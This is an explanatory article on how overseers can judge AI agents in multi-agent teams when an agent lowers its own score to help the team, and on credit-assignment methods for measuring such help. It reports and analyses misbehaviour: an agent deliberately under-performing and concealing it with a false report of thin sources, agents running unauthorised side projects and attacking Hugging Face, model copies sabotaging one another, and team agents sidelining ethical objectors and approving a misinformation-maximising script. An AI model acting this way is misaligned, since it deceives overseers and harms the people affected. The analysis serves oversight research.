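# Overseeing AI agents that fail their own task to help their team

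## What counts as a sacrifice for the team

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work together on one task. Each agent here is a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, running in a loop. The model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. One agent may do badly at its own part of the task because that helps the rest of the team. An overseer is the person or model that judges the agents' conduct for training, evaluation or intervention. It may mistake a helpful choice for a fault if it sees only that one agent's work, and it may also mistake a fault, or an attempt to cover one up, for a helpful choice.

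### Teams of language-model agents

Many such teams have a hierarchy. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The parts are subtasks, and the agents that receive them are subagents. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a test of how well models do the orchestrator's job, write the arrangement down formally. For a task x, the process is

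S(x) = (o, H, Πₒ, Πₕ, U, B)

Here o is the orchestrator and H the set of subagent configurations it can draw on. Πₒ and Πₕ are the policies by which the orchestrator and the subagents choose their next actions. U stands for the tools and outside environments, and B for the execution budget, which may limit steps, time, money or the number of agents. The orchestrator creates a subagent by setting its role, model, tools and local context, which is the prompt that describes its subtask. A subagent therefore has a narrow view of the whole task. The budget matters most for what follows, because if two subagents share an allowance of searches, each search one uses leaves fewer for the other.

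These teams can be large. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, launched its agent swarm with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April announcement of the next model, gives higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's undated product page, *Agent Swarm*, still gives a limit of 300 subagents. In one job described on that page, 300 subagents searched in parallel for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Few overseers will read 300 transcripts to learn why the results for one niche were incomplete.

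Other teams have no orchestrator. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. In a team like that, an agent that spends its first hours building a tool for everybody will find fewer flaws itself.

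A local score measures how well one agent did its own subtask, without regard to the rest of the team. The team objective is the result that the people the system works for want from it as a whole. An agent's local score can differ from how well the team meets that objective. Moonshot used both kinds of measure to train the orchestrator of K2.5, whose reward at first included the share of subtasks that subagents finished and the quality of the final answer. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) warns against inferring one from the other, because a correct final answer "does not guarantee flawless subagent execution" and a failed task does not mean that every subagent erred.

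### Three conditions

Suppose an agent can do act *a* or some alternative *b*. Write L for its local score and G for how well the group does. Doing *a* is a sacrifice when

1. the agent expects a lower L from *a* than from *b*;
2. the agent expects a higher G from *a* than from *b*;
3. the agent does *a* because of that gain in G, and would have done *b* if it had expected no gain.

Both expectations are those the agent holds when it chooses, so its act still counts as a sacrifice if a teammate wastes the help. In the third condition, "because" means that the agent would have acted differently if it had not expected the group to gain. The word implies nothing about the agent's feelings.

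The "group" in these conditions may have a goal other than the team objective, since agents can make sacrifices for a goal they have set among themselves. A sacrifice is *authorised* only if it serves the team objective and someone entitled to decide has permitted it, in advance or by a standing rule.

Philosophers have debated self-sacrifice in humans for decades, and most of their work carries over to AI agents. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, says that an act of self-sacrifice must at least be voluntary, informed, and worse for the agent than some alternative. Someone who knowingly wrecked their own health for no reason would meet these conditions, because none of them requires the act to be for someone else. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, includes that requirement through a counterfactual much like the third condition above,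 which is that the agent would have chosen differently without a desire for the welfare of others or for justice. A later reply, *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, expresses this requirement as a belief that the action is for someone else's benefit.

Whether an agent made a sacrifice for its team depends on its reason as well as on what it lost and the group gained. A definition based on conduct alone would be easier for an overseer to apply, but it would credit an agent with a sacrifice if its tool happened to break when a teammate could use the spare budget. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, compare behavioural and psychological definitions of altruism and find that the psychological kind fits ordinary usage better. They also complain that both kinds leave out the normative side of altruism. For sacrifice in a team of agents, that omission is useful,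 because the overseer should be able to establish that an agent made a sacrifice before deciding whether it was a good one.

When we apply the idea of sacrifice to agents instead of people, a local score replaces welfare. Overvold criticized the view that a person's self-interest is whatever that person, fully informed, most wants to do. On that view nobody can sacrifice their own interest, because any voluntary and informed act is already the one they most wanted. (Heathwood replies that a desire-based theory can avoid this problem if it counts how well a life satisfies the desires within it.) A local score avoids the problem because somebody other than the agent sets the scale. An agent can therefore prefer the lower-scoring act without contradiction, and nobody has to settle first whether a language model has interests.

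The three conditions set no minimum loss, so an agent that gives away one search in fifty can meet them. Overvold remarks in a note that people presumably keep the word "self-sacrifice" for very great losses. In practice an overseer will want a threshold, if only because local scores are noisy.

### Cases near the line

A search agent might skip the usual database and try an obscure archive because it thinks the archive gives it a better chance. If it finds nothing, its score drops, but this is ordinary exploration that went wrong. The first condition isn't met, because the agent expected its score to rise. Heathwood similarly sets aside cases where a person forgoes a good by accident. If the agent instead expected to find little in the archive and searched it so that nine teammates wouldn't have to, that would be a sacrifice, even though the search log could be identical.

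A subagent makes no sacrifice when an orchestrator stops it, because it didn't choose to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists stopping as one of five decisions an orchestrator has to learn, along with when to create subagents, whom to delegate to, how to communicate and how to combine the results. Kimi K2.6 has something similar in a research preview, where, according to Moonshot AI, the coordinator detects that an agent has failed or stalled and reassigns its task. The stalled agent ends with a low local score but has sacrificed nothing, and neither has a subagent that hands over its budget only because the orchestrator ordered it to. The orchestrator makes no sacrifice either, as long as its own score is the team's result. A subagent does make a sacrifice if it asks the orchestrator to stop it to free budget for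 the others.

Favours that will be returned are harder to classify, because the result depends on the period the overseer considers. Suppose one agent lends another ten searches in the morning and expects twenty back in the afternoon. It expects to lose searches over the morning but gain them over the day. Heathwood would find no net sacrifice here, and finds none when a donor would feel so guilty about not giving that giving leaves the donor better off. A local score therefore needs a stated period that is long enough to include the returned favour. If the agent expects only four of its ten searches back, it has still made a sacrifice, though one worth less than ten searches.

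An agent that refuses to write code for breaking into a stranger's server scores zero on that subtask. If it refuses because the code would harm the stranger, or because a rule forbids the work, it does not meet the third condition, even if the refusal helps the team. Calling this a sacrifice would be a mistake, because an overseer may well want to encourage agents to put such concerns above the group, but restrain them from putting the group above their own scores. Some refusals do meet all three conditions. For example, an agent told to delete a shared file may decline because three teammates still need it.

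An agent also makes no sacrifice when it gives up resources that could no longer help its own task. Suppose its only source goes offline, so it now expects 0.1 on its subtask whatever it does, and it passes its remaining searches to a teammate. This is a sensible use of the budget, but it fails the first condition, because the right comparison is with what the agent could still have achieved when it chose. An overseer who compares the final 0.1 with the 0.9 that seemed likely at the outset will wrongly credit the agent with sacrificing 0.8.

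An experiment by Anthropic produced a case that two of these readings could explain. Researchers set three copies of one model to move the same program into three different programming languages, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The copies mostly sabotaged one another, but in some runs all but one gave up and refused to escalate further. One agent, deciding whether to lock its rivals out, compared that option with "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live system). An agent that withdrew to keep the live system working for everyone would meet the three conditions, but one that withdrew because it thought its own migration was hopeless would not. In both cases, someone reading the record of the agent's actions would see that it stopped working on an unfinished job.

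### Agents A and B

In this invented example, agents A and B are subagents in a research team, each with its own question. A has 50 search calls and would score 0.9 if it used them all on its own question. Instead, it gives 40 of them to B, whose question matters more to the final answer. A scores only 0.3 with its remaining ten calls, but the team's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

A has given up 0.6 in local score for a 0.25 gain in the team's chance of success. These figures are on different scales, so comparing their sizes does not show whether the trade is good. If the people who run the system care only about the final answer, it is a very good trade, because they can expect 75 successes in 100 such tasks instead of 50.

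In a second version, A keeps its calls, but its search tool breaks after the tenth, and A again scores 0.3. This is a malfunction, a shortfall the agent did not choose, caused by error, missing ability or a broken tool. In a third version, the tool works and A has all its calls, but it answers its question badly on purpose and hides why, for example by reporting that the sources were thin. This is concealment, which means hiding from the overseer what the agent did or why, whether or not the act helped the team.

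The local score is 0.3 in every version, so to tell the versions apart an overseer has to ask whether the agent chose the shortfall, whose objective it served, and whether the agent disclosed it. The answers vary independently, as some further variations on the example show, so an agent may hide a helpful choice or disclose a harmful one.

| What happens (A scores 0.3 every time) | Did A choose the shortfall? | Whose objective did it serve? | Did A disclose it? |
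|---|---|---|---|
| A gives B 40 calls and reports the transfer | Yes | The team's | Yes |
| A gives B 40 calls and reports that sources were thin | Yes | The team's | No |
| A spends 40 calls on a side project that some agents have started, and reports it | Yes | The side project's | Yes |
| A does the same and reports that sources were thin | Yes | The side project's | No |
| A's tool breaks, the orchestrator passes the 40 unused calls to B, and A reports the error | No | The team's, by luck | Yes |
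| A's tool breaks, the calls go to waste, and A pads its answer with guesses | No | Nobody's | No |

In the second row, A makes a real sacrifice but also conceals it. The team gains the same thing as in the first row, but the overseer is left with the false belief that A's question had few sources. Because of that belief, the overseer may later stop assigning such questions or rate A as a weak researcher.

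The side project in the third and fourth rows may also involve a sacrifice, if A gave up its score to help the agents behind it, but nobody with the authority to approve the project has done so. In July 2026, agents under evaluation attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which showed that this can happen. If agents are open about such a project, the overseer can stop it more easily, but their openness doesn't make it the team's objective.

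In both the first and fifth rows, A scores 0.3 and the team's chance is 0.75. An overseer is likely to have only these two numbers, so even with the team's result added to the local score, the overseer cannot tell whether A chose anything. In the last row, A did not choose the shortfall but did choose to hide it, so an overseer who finds a malfunction still does not know whether A was honest about it.

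The third question needs care in large systems, where information can be lost as it is passed up. In Moonshot AI's Kimi swarm, each subagent keeps its own notes, and only the key conclusions go to the orchestrator. Suppose A writes in its notes that it gave B 40 calls, but the summary sent to the orchestrator leaves this out. An overseer who reads only the summary knows no more than in the second row of the table, even though A has concealed nothing.

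## When judging one agent at a time gives the right answer

If ten subagents each translate one chapter of a manual, an overseer can grade the chapters separately, because the best manual consists of the ten best chapters. This is no longer true if the chapters have to use the same technical terms. A subagent that gives up a better word to match the other nine improves the manual, even though its own chapter is slightly worse. An overseer can safely judge agents one at a time only if the value of each agent's choice doesn't depend too heavily on the others' choices.

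The most exact work on this comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in this field want to score each agent separately because that leaves far fewer actions to rate. Ten agents with three possible actions each have 59,049 joint actions but only 30 individual ones.

### When the best parts make the best whole

Suppose a function Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ) rates each action uᵢ open to agent i, given τᵢ, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Another function, Q(τ, u), gives the reward the team can expect from the joint action u = (u₁, …, u_N). Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the name "individual-global-max" to the condition that makes the separate ratings safe to use:

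argmax Q(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Q_N(τ_N, u_N))

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. The condition is that the team's best joint action consists of each agent's top-rated action. If the ratings meet this condition, an overseer only has to check that each agent took its top-rated action. The ratings can still be badly wrong about how much a second-best action hurts the team, because the condition only covers top-rated actions.

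*QMIX* (2018) introduced a training method of the same name that guarantees this agreement. It combines the agents' ratings into an estimate of the team's reward, using a monotonic function, which is one where raising any agent's rating never lowers the team's estimate:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

An earlier method, VDN, adds the ratings up, and addition is one of many monotonic functions. With any of them, if every agent takes its top-rated action, swapping any of these actions for lower-rated ones cannot raise the team's estimate. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer version of the same work, points out that the agents don't need exact addition, because only their top choices have to match the team's.

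When the team's true reward is a monotonic function of the local scores, an agent cannot help the team by choosing an action with a lower local score. An overseer who marks down low scores will therefore never punish a useful sacrifice.

### A pair that separate scores misjudge

Son and colleagues tested these methods on a small game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, here called X, Y and Z, and share one payoff.

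| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: X** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: Y** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: Z** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

X might stand for moving to a new file format, which works well if both agents do it and breaks the program if only one does. Suppose an overseer rates each of agent 1's actions by its average payoff with a partner who chooses at random. X averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, while Y and Z each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Agent 2's averages are the same, so an overseer who judges the agents separately would steer both away from X, and they would end up with a pair of actions worth 0 instead of the pair worth 8. If agent 2 chooses X with probability p, agent 1 does better with X only when 8p − 12(1 − p) > −12p, which means p > 3/8.

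The trained algorithms made the same mistake. After 20,000 steps in which the agents acted at random, VDN estimated the value of (X, X) at −5.42, the lowest of its nine estimates. QMIX estimated −8.08 for each of the five pairs that contain X and roughly 0 for the other four. The true average for the five pairs is −8.

Monotonic mixing could have kept X as the top choice here by giving 8 to (X, X) and −6 to the other eight pairs. The squared error over the nine pairs would have been 288. Training instead settled near a table with −8 wherever X appears and 0 elsewhere, which has an error of 320. With some other payoffs, even the closest monotonic fit picks the wrong pair. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a matrix on which an idealised QMIX that visits all pairs equally often fails to pick the best one.

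Now suppose agent 1 knows that its partner will choose X, and chooses X too. Its average-based score drops from −4 to −5.3, while the team's payoff rises from −12 to 8. If it did this for the team's sake, it made a sacrifice, and an overseer who saw only its score would penalize it for making the best move available.

Separate ratings can get this game right. Son and colleagues' method rated X at 3.84 for one agent and 4.16 for the other, and rated Y and Z lower. To do this, it also had to learn the joint payoffs and use them to correct the separate ratings. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) dropped the monotonic constraint and recovered every payoff in a similar game that has a payoff of 12 in place of 8. However, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that some problems may not allow such a factorisation. Suppose (X, X) is best on some days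 and (Y, Y) on others, and only agent 2 can see which kind of day it is. Agent 1's ratings have to be the same on both kinds of day, so they will be wrong on one of them.

### Private rewards that rise with the team's

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which rewards to give individual agents so that the whole system does well when each agent pursues its own reward. They concluded that an agent's private reward should rise exactly when the team's does. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999), they call a system "factored" if a change to one agent alone, including the change's later effects, raises that agent's private reward if and only if it raises the team's.

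This requirement covers every change a single agent might make, whereas individual-global-max covers only the best actions. But it leaves out changes that two agents have to make together. If both agents in the game above receive the team's payoff, the system is trivially factored, but a pair at (Y, Y) will stay there because either agent would lower the payoff from 0 to −12 by switching to X alone. So if a change in an agent's behavior raises its score in a factored team, an overseer can infer that the agent helped, but not that the team found the best plan.

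Shared budgets easily break the requirement. In the earlier example, agent A can raise its own score by keeping the search calls it would have given to B, but this lowers the team's chance of success.

Judging one agent at a time can fail when agents congest a shared bottleneck. Tumer and Wolpert describe two routers that can each send a packet over a shared link, at a cost of x³ for a load of x, or over a second link at a cost of 2x. Alone, either router would prefer the shared link, which costs 1 instead of 2. If both use it, the cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their second option. The team's cost here is the sum of the private costs, so making private rewards add up to the team's reward is not enough to prevent the problem. Another plausible test is that any change which benefits every agent must also benefit the team. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed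 Dynamical Systems*, systems can pass this test and still quickly reach the worst result.

Braess' paradox is a sharper example. Six travellers split evenly between two routes, and each trip takes 83 units of time. Someone then builds a fast road linking the routes, and once each traveller has picked the fastest path available, every trip takes 92. No traveller can shorten their trip by switching alone. An overseer who compared each traveller's choice with their other options would judge all six decisions correct. A fast tool that every subagent may call could slow a team of language-model agents in the same way.

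Local scores also mislead when success is all-or-nothing. If a program runs only when every module compiles, a subagent that fixes its own module earns a higher local score, but the team still gets nothing if another module is broken. Son and colleagues built a hunting game of this kind, in which the team earned 1 if at least two predators caught a prey together and was penalized if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

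Giving every agent the team's whole reward restores the alignment. But Tumer and Wolpert note that in a large system, an agent can hardly tell what its own actions added to that total. An overseer would have the same difficulty. Difference rewards and Shapley values are ways to separate one agent's contribution from the rest.

### Every step right and the team wrong

In most of these cases, an overseer risks marking down an agent that helped. An overseer can also make the opposite error and approve every agent in a team that failed. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves from three premises that there is a limit on what anyone can get right from incomplete information (the Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem).

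1. The world is in some state x, and each state has a set C(x) of valid actions, which break no rule, budget or permission in that state.
2. The decision-maker sees only an observation y = Ω(x), and several states may produce the same y.
3. The decision-maker chooses from y alone, and so does the same thing in every state that produces y.

A policy that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y, the states that produce y share at least one valid action. The policy can't tell those states apart, so its action at y must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if they always share a valid action, the policy can pick it. If k states produce the same observation and no two of them share a valid action, a policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability at most 1/k in the worst case, because its probabilities of success in those states add up to at most one.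 More discussion doesn't help either, because messages computed from what the agents have already seen can't add a fact that none of them has seen.

Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read a log of 60 changes to a setting and had to name its current version. With the last event visible, the model solved all 40. With that event hidden, three different histories produced the same log, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned longer, worked with a second agent as verifier or took a majority vote. When it was given one sentence naming the current version, it solved all 40 again. Heng's task design made this result almost certain, but it shows that a capable model cannot make up for a missing fact with more reasoning.

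The theorem applies to overseers as well as agents. Agent A's score and the team's chance of success could be the same after a sacrifice as after a broken tool, so no method that uses only those two numbers can be right more than half the time in the worst case. This limit doesn't apply if the overseer can answer "I can't tell", which is correct in both cases. More generally, the impossibility result doesn't hold whenever some cautious action is valid in all the states that look the same.

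### Twenty runs that nobody owned

Heng's opening example is a team that shares a limit of 20 command runs. The task comes from the benchmark in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which divides work among a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. The operating system enforces the division, so no single role can read the full requirements, edit the files and also certify the result. In Heng's account, each agent has good reasons for its runs and no single run is a mistake, but the team still uses about three times its limit.

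Heng explains the overspending with a result separate from the theorem, which is that agents who each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If a team has 10 runs left, two agents may each validly plan to use 6, and together they will use 12. The overspending does not follow from the theorem, because an agent that cannot see the total could always stay within the limit by stopping.

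| Arrangement (five runs each) | Runs that broke the limit of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 |
| Team that can see the live total | 4 |
| Software refuses the 21st call | 0 |
| Fixed quotas for each role | 0 |

Ordinary teams made 57 to 72 calls. Showing teams the live total cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of five still went over the limit. Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner that can refuse the next call. The samples are small and all come from one model, though the difference between showing the total and enforcing the limit is large. Heng describes every agent as right, which fits the ordinary teams better than the teams that saw the total. An agent that makes the 21st call when it can see the total has made a mistake that an overseer could find in that agent's record.

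An overseer also has to count the right thing. In Heng's first trial, a budget guard had no effect because it tracked an internal ledger rather than the 22 to 67 shell commands the teams were issuing.

### Teams that behaved worse than their members

A broken spending limit is easy to define, but a team can also overlook an ethical rule that each member would follow if it worked alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business plan in a situation modelled on a real US enforcement action, such as one over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender, where misinformation drew more views, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients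 to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

For the consultancy tasks, a language model graded each plan once for business value and once for ethics, using a rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The software tasks had measured outcomes, such as the share of misinformation among the recommended articles. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents on average. In a summary under the same title on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shen and colleagues give the scores from a task in which a bank wanted more profit from loans. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics because it refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed something else. The team's plan, which picked out customers from low-income areas, scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

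On the original scale of 1 to 7, Opus 4.1 agents working alone scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned perfect ethics scores. When the researchers removed the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points. Human raters who read 74 of the plans also rated single agents higher on ethics, with averages of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams.

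In the software tasks, Shen and colleagues found that agents solved their subproblems in isolation and no agent tracked the ethical goal for the whole system. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards to the news recommender, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams almost never did. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that reviewed the script had itself built a more balanced algorithm, but approved it. An overseer who graded the reviewer only on whether it tested and approved its tickets would see nothing wrong.

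Some of the consultancy's failures were visible in individual records. Agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later messages. Local scores would have misjudged the senders, because an agent that stops to object contributes less to the plan and may look like the weak member of the team. An agent that objects out of concern for the borrowers is not making a sacrifice for the team, but an overseer who saw only its output could easily mistake the objection for a malfunction.

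The gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the team's ethics penalty fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 for the news recommender. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. All five models in the study date from 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current models. Still, the results show that an overseer cannot assume a team will behave as well as its members do alone.

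### What the agent's own record leaves out

An overseer needs different facts depending on how the agents' work is connected.

| How the agents are connected | What the overseer needs besides the agent's record |
|---|---|
| Their choices have to match | What the other agent chose, and the payoff for the pair |
| They share a budget | The limit, the total spent, and what teammates could do with the rest |
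| They share a link or tool | How heavily others use it, and what each extra use costs them |
| The team succeeds only if every part does | The state of the other parts |
| Different situations look the same to them | The fact that separates the situations, and who could see it |
| A rule applies to the combined result | The original instructions, each agent's brief, and the finished product |

With these facts, an overseer can judge whether an act helped the team. To judge whether the agent was at fault, the overseer must also know what the agent could see when it acted. For example, an agent is not at fault if it named the wrong version because someone hid the last event from it.

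Adding only the team's final result would not be enough. Kim and colleagues warn that a team's pass rate can hide whether the agents coordinated or one role did another's work.

### Whether better task decomposition removes the problem

One could reply that these are all planning failures. A good orchestrator would make local judgement safe by giving each subagent a part that doesn't affect the others and a brief containing every rule it has to follow.

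Judging one agent at a time gives the right answer for some tasks. Heng's test for whether two agents can safely work in parallel is that neither may change anything the other changes or relies on. Dividing a budget can also work. When Heng gave the Executor 14 of the 20 runs and the Verifier 6, no team overspent, and four of five passed the full task. Two of five had passed when software enforced one shared total, though that trial also had a stricter rule for signing off the work.

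Quotas prevent one agent from using another's unused share. If agent A has to keep all its search calls, it scores well, but the team loses the gain from helping B. The overseer judges A correctly only because A can no longer sacrifice its own score to help B. To get the same benefit from quotas, the orchestrator would have to know in advance that B's question mattered more.

Orchestrators often lack that foresight. In the software tasks, Shen and colleagues found that agents usually discovered the conflict between business and ethics only while doing the work, so the original briefs could not mention it. They also varied the hierarchy, size, roles and contacts of 90 consultancies, and the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. Even a complete brief can go out of date. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed partway through, with a checker that received only the information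 it had needed at the start. The checker accepted 3,961 invalid actions when it kept the old rules, and blocked 2,618 valid ones when it received the new rules but not the new facts they depended on.

In the payoff game, an orchestrator could tell both agents to choose X, and an overseer could check whether each one obeyed. But the orchestrator would first have to know the joint payoffs. Dividing a task well therefore still requires someone to understand the whole team, but at an earlier stage. Before relying on local scores, an overseer has to check how the task was divided, and check again whenever the rules change or an agent discovers something the plan left out.

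## Measuring what an action did for the team

When local scores mislead, an overseer can try to measure how much each agent's action changed the team's result. Researchers call this credit assignment. They developed it to train agents, because an agent can only learn to help its team if its reward reflects the help it gave. An overseer can use the same calculations to check whether an agent with a low local score helped the team.

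The simplest method gives every agent the full reward for the team's result. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, illustrate its weakness with two agents that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Some Solvers did better alone, but with a shared reward the Thinker still gets credit whenever the Solver is right, even if the reasoning was useless.

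A shared reward carries very little information about each agent. In the earlier example, agent A gives 40 of its 50 search calls to agent B, which raises the team's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75. The reward on a single task is 1 or 0, and either could follow whatever A did, so the gain shows up only in averages over many tasks. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 28 tasks with the transfer and 28 without. If the transfer raised the team's chance of success by only 0.025, it would take about 3,200 of each.

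### Comparing an action with a default

The difference reward subtracts what the team would have achieved if one agent had done something standard instead:

Dᵢ = G(u) − G(u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G(u) is the team's result when the agents take the joint action u, u₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. If agent i switches to another action, only the first term changes, so its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's result. This makes the reward "factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's sense. The subtraction also removes what the others would have achieved anyway, which makes agent i's own effect easier to see.

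For A and B, the overseer needs the team's chance of success in four cases.

| | B wastes any extra calls | B uses any extra calls well |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its calls** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **A gives 40 calls to B** | 0.40 | 0.75 |

If B wastes the calls, the team does worse than if A had kept them, because A has weakened its own answer without helping B. If A's default is to keep its calls and B's default is to waste any it receives, A's difference reward is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 and B's is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. These add up to 0.60, although the team gained only 0.25. Each reward is the amount the team would have lost if that agent alone had taken its default action. The gain depends on both agents, so both rewards include the full gain.

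Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the fixed default with the agent's own usual behaviour. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, which is a second model that predicts the team's reward Q(s, u) for a joint action u in situation s. The credit for agent i is

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ))

The sum covers every action u′ᵢ that agent i might have taken, each weighted by its probability given the agent's history τᵢ. The other agents' actions stay the same. If A gives its calls away in one task out of five, a transfer scores 0.75 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.50) = 0.20. If A does so in four tasks out of five, the same transfer scores 0.05.

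The transfer helps the team equally in both cases. The lower figure makes sense for training, because an established habit needs little more encouragement. But an overseer who used it to measure helpfulness would underrate A because A is reliably helpful.

### Dividing the gain between A and B

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the team's gain among its members. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and note how much the result changes when agent i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of joining:

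φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. The term v(S) is the result when only the members of S take part. The first bracket is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

Two agents can join in two orders. An agent that has joined acts as it did in the real run, and one that hasn't follows its default. If A joins first, its transfer lowers the team's chance of success by 0.10, and B then raises it by 0.35. If B joins first, it adds nothing because it has no extra calls to use, and A's transfer then raises the chance by 0.25.

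- A's Shapley value is (−0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.075.
- B's Shapley value is (0.35 + 0)/2 = 0.175.

These add up to the gain of 0.25. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for training language-model teams, gives three reasons to call the division fair: the credits add up to the total gain, agents who contribute equally receive equal credit, and an agent who changes nothing receives none. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions and a fourth, that credits from separate games add together.

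### Why A earns 0.25 by one method and 0.075 by the other

Both figures are correct. They differ because the difference reward assumes that B uses the calls well, while the Shapley value gives half the weight to a case in which B wastes them.

Suppose B uses extra calls well with probability q. A's transfer then changes the team's chance of success by

0.25q − 0.10(1 − q) = 0.35q − 0.10

This is 0.25 at q = 1, which is the difference reward, and 0.075 at q = 1/2, which is the Shapley value. The one half comes from averaging over the orders in which agents could join the team, so it doesn't depend on how reliable B is. The transfer is worth making whenever q is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

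The choice of method matters especially when an agent makes a sacrifice, because a sacrifice often does harm until a teammate uses it. Suppose A's transfer alone would have lowered the team's chance of success by 0.30 instead of 0.10. A's difference reward would still be 0.25, but its Shapley value would be (−0.30 + 0.25)/2 = −0.025. An agent that learned from the Shapley value would keep its calls, and the team would go back to succeeding half the time. An overseer should use the difference reward to find out whether A should have kept its calls, given its teammate, though the Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed bonus.

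Redundant agents have the opposite problem. If two agents each find the same crucial fact, and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing. A difference reward with "no contribution" as the default therefore gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Yang and colleagues write that duplicating a teammate's work earns almost nothing under the Shapley value, but in this simple case the duplicate earns as much as the original.

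The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. It requires the team's result for every possible group of agents, which means 32 groups for five agents and 1,024 for ten. For 300 subagents, the number of groups has 91 digits. Yang and colleagues suggest simulating each group by replaying the recorded run up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and a default such as an empty message replaces each missing agent's output. This proposal is theoretical, and they ran no experiments.

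### Running the team without one agent

Researchers who train language-model teams usually settle for removing one agent at a time. Li and colleagues do this for each maths problem in their method, CCPO.

1. The Thinker and Solver answer the problem together four times.
2. The Solver answers it four more times without seeing any reasoning.
3. The Thinker's credit for each joint attempt is the joint result minus the result of a solo attempt.
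4. The method rescales these credits and uses them to train the Thinker.

If a correct answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's reward is 1 when only the pair is right, −1 when only the lone Solver is right, and 0 otherwise. The solo attempt is a separate try, so the reward depends partly on luck. On a problem the Solver gets right half the time, a Thinker whose reasoning the Solver ignores completely would still get 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, and these rewards cancel out only over many attempts.

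Removing the Solver in the same way would leave the pair without an answer, so the Solver instead learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results. The joint result counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

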